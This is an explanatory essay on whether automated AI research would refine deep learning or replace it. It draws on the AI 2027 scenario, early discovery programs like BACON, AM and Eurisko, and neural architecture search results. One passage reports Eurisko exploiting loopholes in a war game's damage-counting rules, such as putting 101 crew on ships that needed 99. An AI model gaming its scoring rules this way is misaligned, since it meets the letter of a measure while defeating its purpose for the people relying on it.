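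AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Together they make a year's progress in algorithms every week and will soon reach "the limits of the Agent-4 paradigm". The plan for Agent-5 is "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved". In one of the scenario's two endings, Agent-4 works out how its own circuits function and rewrites many of its weights as readable code.

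| Stage in the scenario | What changes | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3, March 2027 | Internal state goes back into the early layers | Architecture change |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | Models learn from their own improved answers | Refinement of training |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | New learning algorithms need less data and compute | Refinement |
| Agent-5, late 2027 | Readable code replaces many of the learned weights | Paradigm change |

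The company drops a defining feature of deep learning only in the last row. Before that, it makes many years' worth of algorithmic progress within the paradigm.

The scenario's date of 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year when they published, but their median dates were later. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even when it is unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the group's timelines have since become much shorter, and Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. None of this tests the scenario's claim that refinement comes first, which is the part that matters most for the size of the design change.

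### Patel's argument from mathematics

According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel thought earlier in 2026 that AI learned to do a task only where it had many checkable examples to train on. He then changed his mind about how far such training could go, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he argues that AI research is the kind of work where it succeeds and that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

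Patel's evidence comes from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that these systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians care about proofs largely because proofs can lead to new theories, whereas a company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter. A machine that worked through thousands of small questions would therefore be worth far more to the company than to mathematicians.

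He illustrates this with the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen what attention could do. A persistent system that knows all the related work might shorten such delays. This is a good reason to expect automated research to produce architecture changes, but a weaker reason to expect a new paradigm, because the transformer was not one.

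Patel's argument doesn't depend on a new paradigm. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he imagines automated research making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, all of which took place within deep learning. Much of that progress may not have required new network designs. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text.

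Patel's position is therefore closer to the refinement view than his dates suggest. He expects the first automated researchers to make improvements as large as an architecture change. Their later work could go beyond refinement, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

### What would start the second stage

Anyone who holds the staged view has to explain why systems that got better by refining deep learning would stop refining it. In *AI 2027*, they run out of refinements. The scenario gives an example in which people would need another five to ten years to reach the point where algorithms are hard to improve further, while Agent-4, which makes a year of progress each week, would need five to ten weeks. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. Even if the systems did run out of refinements, they would have a reason to look for a new paradigm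 but might not be able to find one.

The scenario's answer to that is that Agent-4 understands its own circuits. Gradient descent, like natural selection, can get stuck where only a large change would help. A system with that understanding could make the change deliberately, as engineers did when they invented the wheel. This is a real mechanism, but it assumes that Agent-4 can do what interpretability researchers have so far managed only for small parts of a network.

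Kokotajlo relies more on general ability. He told Patel that limitations such as needing too much data would "melt away" once AI research was fully automated and progress accelerated. That may be true of any weakness that more research can fix, but the two sides disagree about whether finding a new paradigm takes a different kind of ability. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that it does, because children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and attach the word later, whereas language models do not gain ideas this way. If that is right, more refinement might never produce a system able to start the second stage. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* also gives about even odds that a language model could beat the smartest person at AI research and still fail to improve itself as far as its hardware allowed.

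A third possible trigger is a different measure of success. Patel suggests measures that don't depend on any paradigm, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Deep learning has less of an advantage on such tests, so an agent working towards them might have a reason to leave it. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he was answering, had objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. A new measure also doesn't remove deep learning's head start, because an untuned design may still score badly on it. The agents would need a rule that gives designs with poor early results time to improve.

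### The points in dispute

The disagreement between these positions, and with those who expect unrecognizable successors, comes down to ten factual questions:

1. Have machines ever discovered new concepts, or have they only solved problems in terms that people gave them?
2. How much have neural architecture search and other automated searches for algorithms changed deep learning?
3. How original are the methods that today's research agents propose?
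4. Does training on published papers keep AI researchers close to what those papers contain?
5. Does enough ordinary research eventually lead to a new paradigm, by using up the easy improvements or exposing failures that no refinement can fix?
6. Could a very large number of AI researchers working in parallel find a paradigm that a smaller human community has missed?
7. Which paradigms do existing chips, data and compute put out of reach, even for a researcher with the right idea?
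8. Do the quantitative forecasts of rapid AI progress depend on a change of paradigm, or would refinement be enough?
9. Would people find successors designed by AI easier or harder to understand than today's networks?
10. How much of AI research would machines have to automate before a change of paradigm became likely?

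## Whether machines have discovered new concepts, from BACON and Eurisko to the proofs of 2026

Computer programs have made different kinds of discoveries since the 1970s. Some find a law that connects quantities people have already chosen to measure. Others find an object or a proof within an existing theory, such as a counterexample to a conjecture. A program that introduces a concept does something different, because it gives people a new term for stating laws and asking questions. "Prime number" and "specific heat" were once new concepts.

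A new paradigm in AI seems to need new concepts. Somebody had to think of storing a machine's knowledge in adjustable weights before anyone could ask how best to adjust them. A program limited to laws and objects it can describe in terms people gave it would be much better suited to refining deep learning than to replacing it. A concept can be new to a program without being new to people. A program that works out for itself what a prime number is adds nothing to mathematics, but it has shown an ability that might later produce a concept that is new to mathematicians too.

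### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others wrote from the late 1970s to find laws in numerical data. Its best-known success was rediscovering Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. D³/P² has the same value for every planet.

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, set out the three rules that BACON used to relate two quantities:

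- If one quantity rises as the other rises, define their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON treats each new ratio or product like any other quantity and applies its three simple rules again, so the rules can lead to a formula with squares and cubes.

*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, which describes the third version, lists Kepler's third law among the program's results, along with the ideal gas law. BACON.3 received each planet's distance, with the Earth's distance as the unit, and the planet's angle as seen from the Sun at different times. The angle grows steadily, so BACON.3 first found a speed for each planet, s, which comes to about one degree a day for the Earth. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, gives the numbers:

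| Quantity | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.387 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 1.524 | 5.199 | 9.539 |
| s | 4.091 | 1.600 | 0.986 | 0.524 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Ds | 1.584 | 1.158 | 0.986 | 0.798 | 0.432 | 0.319 |
| D²s | 0.613 | 0.839 | 0.986 | 1.217 | 2.247 | 3.044 |
| D³s² | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The speed s falls as the distance D rises, so BACON.3 multiplies them to get Ds. That product also falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²s. D²s rises as Ds falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³s², which is constant within the margin of error. A full circle is 360 degrees, so s is 360/P, where P is the period, and D³/P² is therefore constant too.

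Kepler found the law in 1618, after seventeen years of work on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. He thought of it in March, rejected it because of a calculation error, and came back to it in May. BACON.3 needed only three multiplications because its programmers had already chosen the variables, the operations and the margin of error. They had picked distance and angle out of everything one can record about a planet. They measured the angle from the Sun, although astronomers observe from the Earth, and Heeffer found no table of such measurements in the book where Kepler published the law.

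The operations mattered even more in the first version, BACON.1, which worked on three made-up planets with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, show how it went from D/P through D²/P to D³/P². But Heeffer points out that another formula fits these planets exactly:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

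A fourth planet at distance 16 would have distinguished Kepler's law, which gives a period of 64, from this formula, which gives 69. With data on only three planets, BACON.1 arrived at Kepler's law because its programmers had given it products and ratios to work with.

*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people attempted a task like BACON's. They received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. This suggests that much of the difficulty of the original discovery lay in reducing the problem to two columns of numbers.

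Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) mainly criticised BACON for starting from a representation its programmers had made by hand. They argued that it therefore left out "high-level perception", the process by which people make sense of raw data using concepts. Harkness, in *Salient Sentence Summary*, quotes their verdict that BACON works only with "hand-picked, pre-structured data". Chalmers and colleagues also thought that a separate program could not, even in principle, prepare the data and pass it to BACON, because how people represent a situation depends on the context and on what they are thinking about at the time.

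Their criticism applies less to neural networks, which learn from raw data what to detect, but it still applies to a research agent when people have chosen what it measures and which score it optimizes.

BACON's fourth version, BACON.4, came closer to a new concept. The final temperature of a mixture of hot mercury and cold water depends on the two masses, the two starting temperatures and the substances. A program can't multiply by a name like "mercury", so BACON.4 gave each substance a number based on one set of experiments and found that the same numbers explained other experiments. The values were 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol, and physicists call this quantity specific heat.

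Nobody had given BACON.4 that quantity. Langley and Zytkow acknowledge that the first relation it found with these numbers was true by definition, but the later ones made real predictions. So the program introduced a concept, though a very limited one, since its programmers had decided in advance that it should handle names by attaching numbers to them.

### How AM arrived at numbers

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM looked for concepts directly. It started with about 100 elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make new ones and judge how interesting they were. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems, including arithmetic and the fact that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way.

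*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM reached the concept of "same length" by loosening the definition of equal lists that Lenat had given it. Such a definition can be written so that two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal too. When AM dropped the comparison of items, the definition tested only whether the lists ended at the same point, which means that they have the same length.

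AM then looked for a standard form for lists of the same length. It replaced every item with the symbol T, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. These rows of Ts behave like whole numbers, and AM defined addition and multiplication on them. It found that some factorizations, but not most, were pairs, and made a category of the numbers whose only factorization is a pair, which are the primes. When it restricted addition to primes, the results were the even numbers, and it proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

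AM started without any of these concepts, all of which mathematicians already knew. It still got from lists to primes by defining its own terms and using them to define others, which BACON could do only with formulas and attached numbers.

Haase thought AM had done less than it seemed. When Lenat named the rows of Ts "Numbers", he supplied the connection between T, T, T and all the lists with three items. AM itself kept only the row of symbols. It used the rule that had produced this standard form only once. The rule could recognize just a few ways of grouping lists, and a row of identical symbols gave it nothing more to group.

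### Why the programs seemed to work

Lenat's broader explanation was that part of AM's apparent talent for mathematics came from the programming language LISP. AM stored its concepts as short LISP programs and made new ones by changing those programs slightly, for example by removing a condition or combining two functions. John McCarthy had designed LISP with deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short program for one mathematical concept was quite likely to produce another.

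AM slowed down because its heuristics suited the concepts it started with but not the new fields it reached. It needed heuristics about numbers, for instance, but couldn't invent them. Lenat at first thought he could easily fix this by letting the program treat heuristics as one more subject to explore. But in LISP a heuristic was a large block of code, and small changes to it almost always produced a useless rule. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded more generally that representation has a crucial role in forming theories, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers.

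Lenat's next program, Eurisko, used a new language. *EURISKO* explains that the language split each heuristic into dozens of labeled parts, such as the conditions for using it, the actions to take and an estimate of its worth. Changing one part now usually produced a meaningful new rule. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered roughly 1,000 new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. For example, after finding that multiplying is quick but finding all the factors of a number is slow, it produced a heuristic to look for a fast method whenever it needed to reverse an operation. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to mathematics.

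Eurisko could also rewrite the procedure that controlled its own work, which makes it an early attempt at the self-redesign that Good and Yudkowsky wrote about. Lenat reported that this always led to bugs, because the program didn't know enough about programming or learning. Current AI systems know far more about both, so Eurisko's failure is weak evidence of what they could do. Lenat and Brown's explanation, that a program discovers a lot when small changes in its language produce sensible results, is harder to dismiss. If they are right, the standard software for deep learning, which makes it easy to write one neural network after another, should lead to many discoveries about neural networks and few about anything else.

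### Eurisko's winning fleets

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players followed hundreds of pages of rules to design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to the fleets that most human players brought to the tournament. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had ever played the game.

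Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into rules for the next design. Each battle took two to 30 minutes. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships with about 50 adjustable features each, so Eurisko could not try every combination.

Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small missiles. In a typical first exchange, the enemy's 20 large ships destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's and lost five. After five exchanges, all the enemy ships were gone. Eurisko also exploited the way the game counted damage. A hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

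Eurisko won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships. Lenat had reviewed its results every morning and removed heuristics he considered bad, so he gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. But he wrote that all the innovative designs came from the program.

Unlike AM's prime numbers, these fleets were new to everyone. But they were designed within a system that people had defined, and Lenat himself described them as loopholes in the rules, from which a real navy could learn little. One of Eurisko's heuristics, to choose a value that is nearly but not quite extreme, applied to more than a single design and remained useful in 1982, after many of the old designs had become illegal.

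Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in a large, mostly unexplored search space where everyday intuition is a poor guide. The set of possible learning algorithms arguably fits this description better than elementary mathematics does. But Eurisko could test a fleet in minutes, and winning was always clearly defined.

### Robot scientists and an automated paper

Adam and Eve, two laboratory robots that Ross King and colleagues built in Britain, discovered previously unknown facts about nature. Adam, described in 2009, worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must produce certain enzymes but didn't know which genes encoded them. Adam proposed candidates using a model of the yeast's chemistry and data on genes in other organisms. It then grew yeast strains that lacked those genes, measured their growth and concluded which genes encoded the enzymes. King's group confirmed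 its conclusions by hand. Eve tests chemicals as possible drugs. It helped to show that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need for growth.

Scientists had supplied the concepts of a gene and an enzyme, and the form of Adam's hypotheses, that a particular gene is responsible for a particular enzyme. Adam filled in blanks in this existing theory. Much of biology consists of this useful work, but Adam could not have concluded that the theory needed different concepts.

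The AI Scientist has fewer restrictions of this kind, because it can write down any idea its language model can express. It can also work without the code templates that people provided for some of its runs. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this is evidence that the system can produce a competent small study, but hardly any that it can produce a new concept. The paper tested adding a penalty when training a neural network and reported that it didn't bring the hoped-for improvement.

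### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems have made much more important discoveries in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Other arrangements give more, but Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number could never grow much faster than n. More precisely, for any fixed ε above zero, it should stay below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have more pairs than that, so it found an object, and a proof about it, within ordinary geometry.

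According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". But he also noted that nobody had credited the solution itself to any human, and thought nobody should. On this account, the model found a new use for tools that people had developed. Most human mathematicians work this way too, so relying on earlier mathematics doesn't distinguish machines from people.

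Other results may have required new ideas. Claude's August result on prime numbers, for instance, seemed to James Maynard to contain one. Quanta Magazine reports that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have depended on the expertise of the person guiding Claude, which makes it harder to tell where the proof's ideas came from.

To count as a concept, an idea must do more than solve a problem. Other people must be able to use it to ask further questions, as mathematicians did with prime numbers. David Holmes, a coauthor of a declaration on AI and mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally had the idea, written the text, taken responsibility for it and been able to answer questions about it. On this account, an AI system can have the idea behind a proof even if it doesn't do everything an author does.

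There is therefore much less evidence of machine-made concepts than of machine-made proofs. Time may explain part of the difference. People can see at once that a famous conjecture has been settled, but they learn whether a concept is useful only by using it, and the strongest AI results are a few months old. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers on a single day in October 2026, and about half of all new papers in the field now disclose some use of AI. If machines are producing useful concepts, some may already be in these papers, without mathematicians knowing which will last.

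### From proofs to learning algorithms

Inventing a learning paradigm resembles these mathematical problems in that a machine could do it without first having a new concept. A learning algorithm is a program, often a short one, and a machine could find one in the space of possible programs much as it finds a counterexample. People could then study the program and work out why it worked, as Lenat did when he recognized AM's rows of Ts as numbers. This weakens the argument that machines can't find a new paradigm because they don't invent concepts.

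A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof. A correct proof of the right statement settles the question however strange it looks, but a good learning algorithm may score badly until someone has developed it. A good score can also mislead, because an algorithm could exploit something peculiar to the benchmark, much as Eurisko's crew of 101 worked very well under the rules of Traveller but would have been useless in a real navy.

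Mathematicians also had a precise target, since Erdős had written down exactly what would count as a disproof 80 years before the model found one. Nobody has specified as exactly what the successor to deep learning should do, so whoever searches for it has to decide what to measure. BACON's programmers made that decision for the program before it started.

Researchers could state parts of the problem exactly. For example, they could ask for a rule that changes each weight using only the activity of the two units it connects, and that performs as well as backpropagation on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed amount of compute. An AI system could then work on this much as it works on a conjecture, but with experiments instead of a proof. If it succeeded, it would have found a new paradigm by the definition used here, although the researchers would have supplied one of the paradigm's central concepts.

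## What neural architecture search and AI-discovered algorithms changed

For decades, researchers have used computers to search for better neural networks, and since about 2016 they have done so on a large scale. These searches automate only part of research, because people still decide what the computer may change and how to score the result. But the searches have a longer record than today's research agents, and nearly everything found this way is a refinement of deep learning.

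### How a search works

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide neural architecture search into three parts: a search space of possible designs, a search method that picks which designs to try, and an evaluation method that estimates how good each one is, usually by training it and testing it on unseen examples. Whole networks have too many parts to search over freely, so people usually have the program design a small block, called a cell, and then stack copies of it in a fixed outline.

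Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, made a space small enough to train every design in it. A cell has four points, and each point connects to all the later ones, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 connections. Each connection does one of five things:

- nothing
- pass the data on unchanged
- apply a 1-by-1 convolution
- apply a 3-by-3 convolution
- average each 3-by-3 patch

A convolution applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. Six connections with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells.

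All of these cells go into the same layout: an opening convolution, three groups of five identical cells with fixed blocks between them, and a final layer that classifies the image. Every design in the space is therefore a convolutional image network. Dong and Yang trained them all by gradient descent with the same settings. No choice of cell could produce a transformer, let alone a system that stores its knowledge outside learned weights.

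A perfect search of this space wouldn't gain much either. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the best of the 15,625 designs gets 94.37% right, compared with 93.97% for ResNet, which people designed in 2015.

Bigger spaces mostly contain more designs of the same kind. In the most influential one, from *DARTS* (2018), a cell has four points to design. Point number k takes its input from two of the k + 1 points before it and applies one of seven operations to each input, so the number of cells is

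(1 × 3 × 6 × 10) × 7⁸ ≈ 10⁹

Each network in this search space uses two kinds of cell, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible networks. According to *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2022), almost all the other common cell spaces are simpler or more complicated versions of this one. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, notes that the 10¹⁸ networks perform fairly similarly.

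### Zoph and Le's 800 processors

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that made the field popular, Zoph and Le (2016) of Google trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. The controller chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer in turn. A program built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy, and reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to high accuracy.

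For CIFAR-10, Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best design had an error rate of 4.47%. They then widened every layer by hand, which cut the error rate to 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the closest human design. A more efficient version of that human design did better, at 3.46%.

Zoph and Le also had the controller design a recurrent cell for predicting text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that the next word could be, according to the model, so lower is better. The new cell scored 62.4, beating the previous record of 66.0. Its first steps were much like those of the LSTM, the standard recurrent cell of the time. When they put the new cell into Google's translation system without further tuning, the system's BLEU score rose by half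 a point.

An earlier survey, also called *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), reports that the search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, or around 20,000 GPU-days. Later methods cut this to about one GPU-day by sharing weights. They train one large network that contains all the candidate designs, then score each candidate with the weights it inherits instead of training it separately.

### Random designs do almost as well

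Li and Talwalkar tested how much sophisticated search methods were adding. They kept the search space and weight sharing from DARTS, but picked designs at random and took the best. On the Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS (lower is better). Luck also mattered, since a second run of random search reached only 56.5. A network designed by people reached 54.4. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS.

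Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline. They picked a single random design rather than the best of many, trained it fully, and repeated this with ten random seeds. On the Penn Treebank, the random designs averaged 60.1, while three leading search methods averaged 59.9, 60.6 and 62.0. On CIFAR-10, the same three methods beat the random designs by less than half a percentage point.

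Yu and colleagues found two reasons why search had failed to beat random picks. People had built the search spaces so carefully that almost any design in them worked. Weight sharing, which saves computation by not training each design separately, also gave the search poor information. Its ranking of recurrent designs had no correlation with their ranking after full training, and for image networks the correlation was only about 0.2. Without weight sharing, search clearly beat random picks for image networks, so weight sharing caused part of the failure.

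Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, investigated the source of the field's reported progress. They fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Even a deliberately bad list of operations lowered typical scores by only 0.18 points. But changes to the training procedure, including hiding part of each picture and training for longer, made a difference of more than three points. The largest gain by any of eight search methods over random designs on the same data was 0.69 points. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the people who designed the search space and the training procedure.

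Search did better in larger spaces. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, looked for image networks fast enough to run on a phone, in three spaces of growing size:

| Designs in the space | Accuracy of their search | Best of 50 random designs | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| About 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
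| About 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

The lead over random search roughly doubled between the first space and the last. This makes sense because good designs become rarer as people build less of their own knowledge into the space, so a method that can find them becomes more valuable. The lead over the best known designs stayed at about a tenth of a point, though those designs had come partly from earlier searches. Architecture search has had some of its clearest practical success with neural networks for phones.

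### Searches that started from smaller pieces

Google researchers also ran searches that gave the computer more freedom. *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), by David So and colleagues, used an evolutionary search that kept a population of designs, made small random changes to the better ones and dropped the worse ones. The search started with transformers, and the winner was a transformer with some convolutions added.

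*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for designs built from basic operations such as adding, taking a maximum and multiplying matrices. Attention was not one of these operations but could be built from them. The search tried about 25,000 designs and scored each by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of training compute. Two of the changes it found produced most of the gain. One squares the output of the function that turns negative sums into zero. The other blends each query, key and value with those of the two preceding positions. The winning program also contained operations that made no difference to quality, such as a multiplication by −1.12.

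David So and colleagues filled the first population in the Primer search with copies of the transformer, because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down numerically within five minutes of training. They did not let the search change the rule for adjusting the weights, so it could have produced a very different network, but not one that learns without gradients.

The search with the best chance of finding an alternative to deep learning was *AutoML-Zero* (Esteban Real and colleagues, 2020). Each candidate was a program with three initially empty parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the result. The program could use about 65 simple mathematical operations, and Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and other machine-learning concepts. On small problems, the evolutionary search still arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation.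 It then added techniques that people already used, such as averaging the weights over time.

This is some evidence that gradient descent is easy to reach from many starting points, and not just a habit of human researchers. It's weak evidence that nothing better exists, because the tasks were tiny, mainly telling two kinds of shrunken image apart, and gradient descent works well on those. The search could also miss a method that has no useful halfway stage, as natural selection did with the wheel.

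The Lion optimizer came out of a similar search over programs, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues started from AdamW and reported in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). After people had simplified the winning program, it came down to two lines, where g is the current gradient and m a running average of earlier ones:

direction of the step = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

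Apart from weight decay, Lion changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradients only to set the direction. It stores one running average per weight, where AdamW stores two. Optimizers that use only the sign already existed, so Lion was new mainly in computing two different averages, one to set the direction and one to store for the next step. Muon, which people invented the following year, is now common in the leading language models, while the machine-discovered Lion is not.

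*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), by Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind project that searched for a learning rule rather than a network design. In reinforcement learning, such a rule takes what an agent did and what reward followed, and produces new targets for the agent's predictions and choices. People normally write the rule as equations. The team used a neural network instead, let many agents learn from its targets, and adjusted it by gradient descent so that later agents would earn more reward. The result is a new way of training, but the team found it by gradient descent, which also still trains the agents that use it.

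AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to propose edits to a program and a test to select which edits to keep. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, and it sped up an important calculation in training Gemini by 23%. Gemini therefore helped to train its own successors. But the speedup saved only about 1% of Gemini's training time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* states that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement," and nobody has shown that this saving made the next round of improvements larger.

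| Search | Reported gain | Adoption | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | Same translation quality as a large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights | Google's Meena chatbot in 2020, but few later models | Component changes |
| AutoML-Zero | About 84% on small image tasks, against 82% for a simple hand-designed network | Research only | Rediscovery of deep learning |
| Primer | 4.2 times less training compute at 500 million weights, 3 times less at 1.9 billion | Squared function used in Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models and the NanoGPT speedrun | Component changes |
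| Lion | Up to 5 times less compute in one image-training task, about equal to Adam or somewhat better on text | Google's search advertising and a few language models | Component change |
| Discovered reinforcement learning rule | Better than all existing rules on 57 Atari games, and strong on games it had not seen | Evidence so far from games and simulated tasks | Refinement of training |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity recovered | In daily use at Google | Refinement of the surrounding software |

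Some of these gains are large. Primer cut the compute for a small model by three quarters, and the same cut for a large model would save a company a great deal of money. The 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered is also substantial. But the largest savings came from particular comparisons, often with an old baseline, and most makers of language models didn't adopt Primer as a whole. AlphaEvolve's changes have the surest benefits, but they are the furthest from the design of the network.

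### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

ASI-Arch was meant to go beyond architecture search by having language models propose designs and write the code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than with its square, as in the transformer. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory is a matrix. For each new word, DeltaNet looks up what the matrix currently returns for that word's key, then corrects the matrix using the difference between that result and the right value.

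One language model proposes a change and writes the code, another checks it, a program trains the new network, and a further model analyzes the result for the next round. The proposals draw on earlier experiments and on a database of notes from about 100 papers. Candidates had to pass through three sizes:

| Stage | Weights | Training text | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks |
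| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | Best design 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

The whole project took around 20,000 GPU-hours. In the final test, Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.34 points over 14 benchmarks, so Xu and colleagues describe their best gain as nearly three times Mamba2's. Design rules that ASI-Arch drew from its results also improved three related kinds of network by 0.14 to 2.05 points. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and announced a scaling law for scientific discovery.

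The results don't support claims that large. A one-point difference on these benchmarks is hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same test, and most of that gap came from a single set of yes-or-no questions. Alibaba nevertheless chose Gated DeltaNet for its Qwen3-Next model. The text-prediction scores are better evidence for ASI-Arch, because all five finalists predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet did.

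The finalists also trained more slowly than DeltaNet, at 3,426 to 4,168 tokens per second compared with 5,063, and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every network on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more in the time a finalist took. Some of the finalists' advantage might disappear if the networks were compared at equal training time, which is how So and colleagues scored their candidates for Primer.

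The evidence for the supposed scaling law is that the number of successful designs rose steadily with the number of experiments. But three quarters of all candidates passed the first stage, and about 70% of those selected for the second stage passed that too. When most attempts succeed, more attempts will produce more successes whether or not the designs keep getting better. We also don't know how well random combinations of the same parts would have done. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with another evolutionary program, OpenEvolve, which produced far fewer valid designs.

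Working without a fixed search space also gave less freedom than it sounds. A language model that classified the source of each design idea traced 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to earlier experiments and only 10.1% to original thinking. Among the 105 successful designs, it classed 6.6% of the ideas as original. These labels are rough, but they fit the designs themselves. The best ones send information along several parallel paths and use learned gates to set how much each path contributes. Gates and convolutions were already familiar, so these are component changes on the three-level scale.

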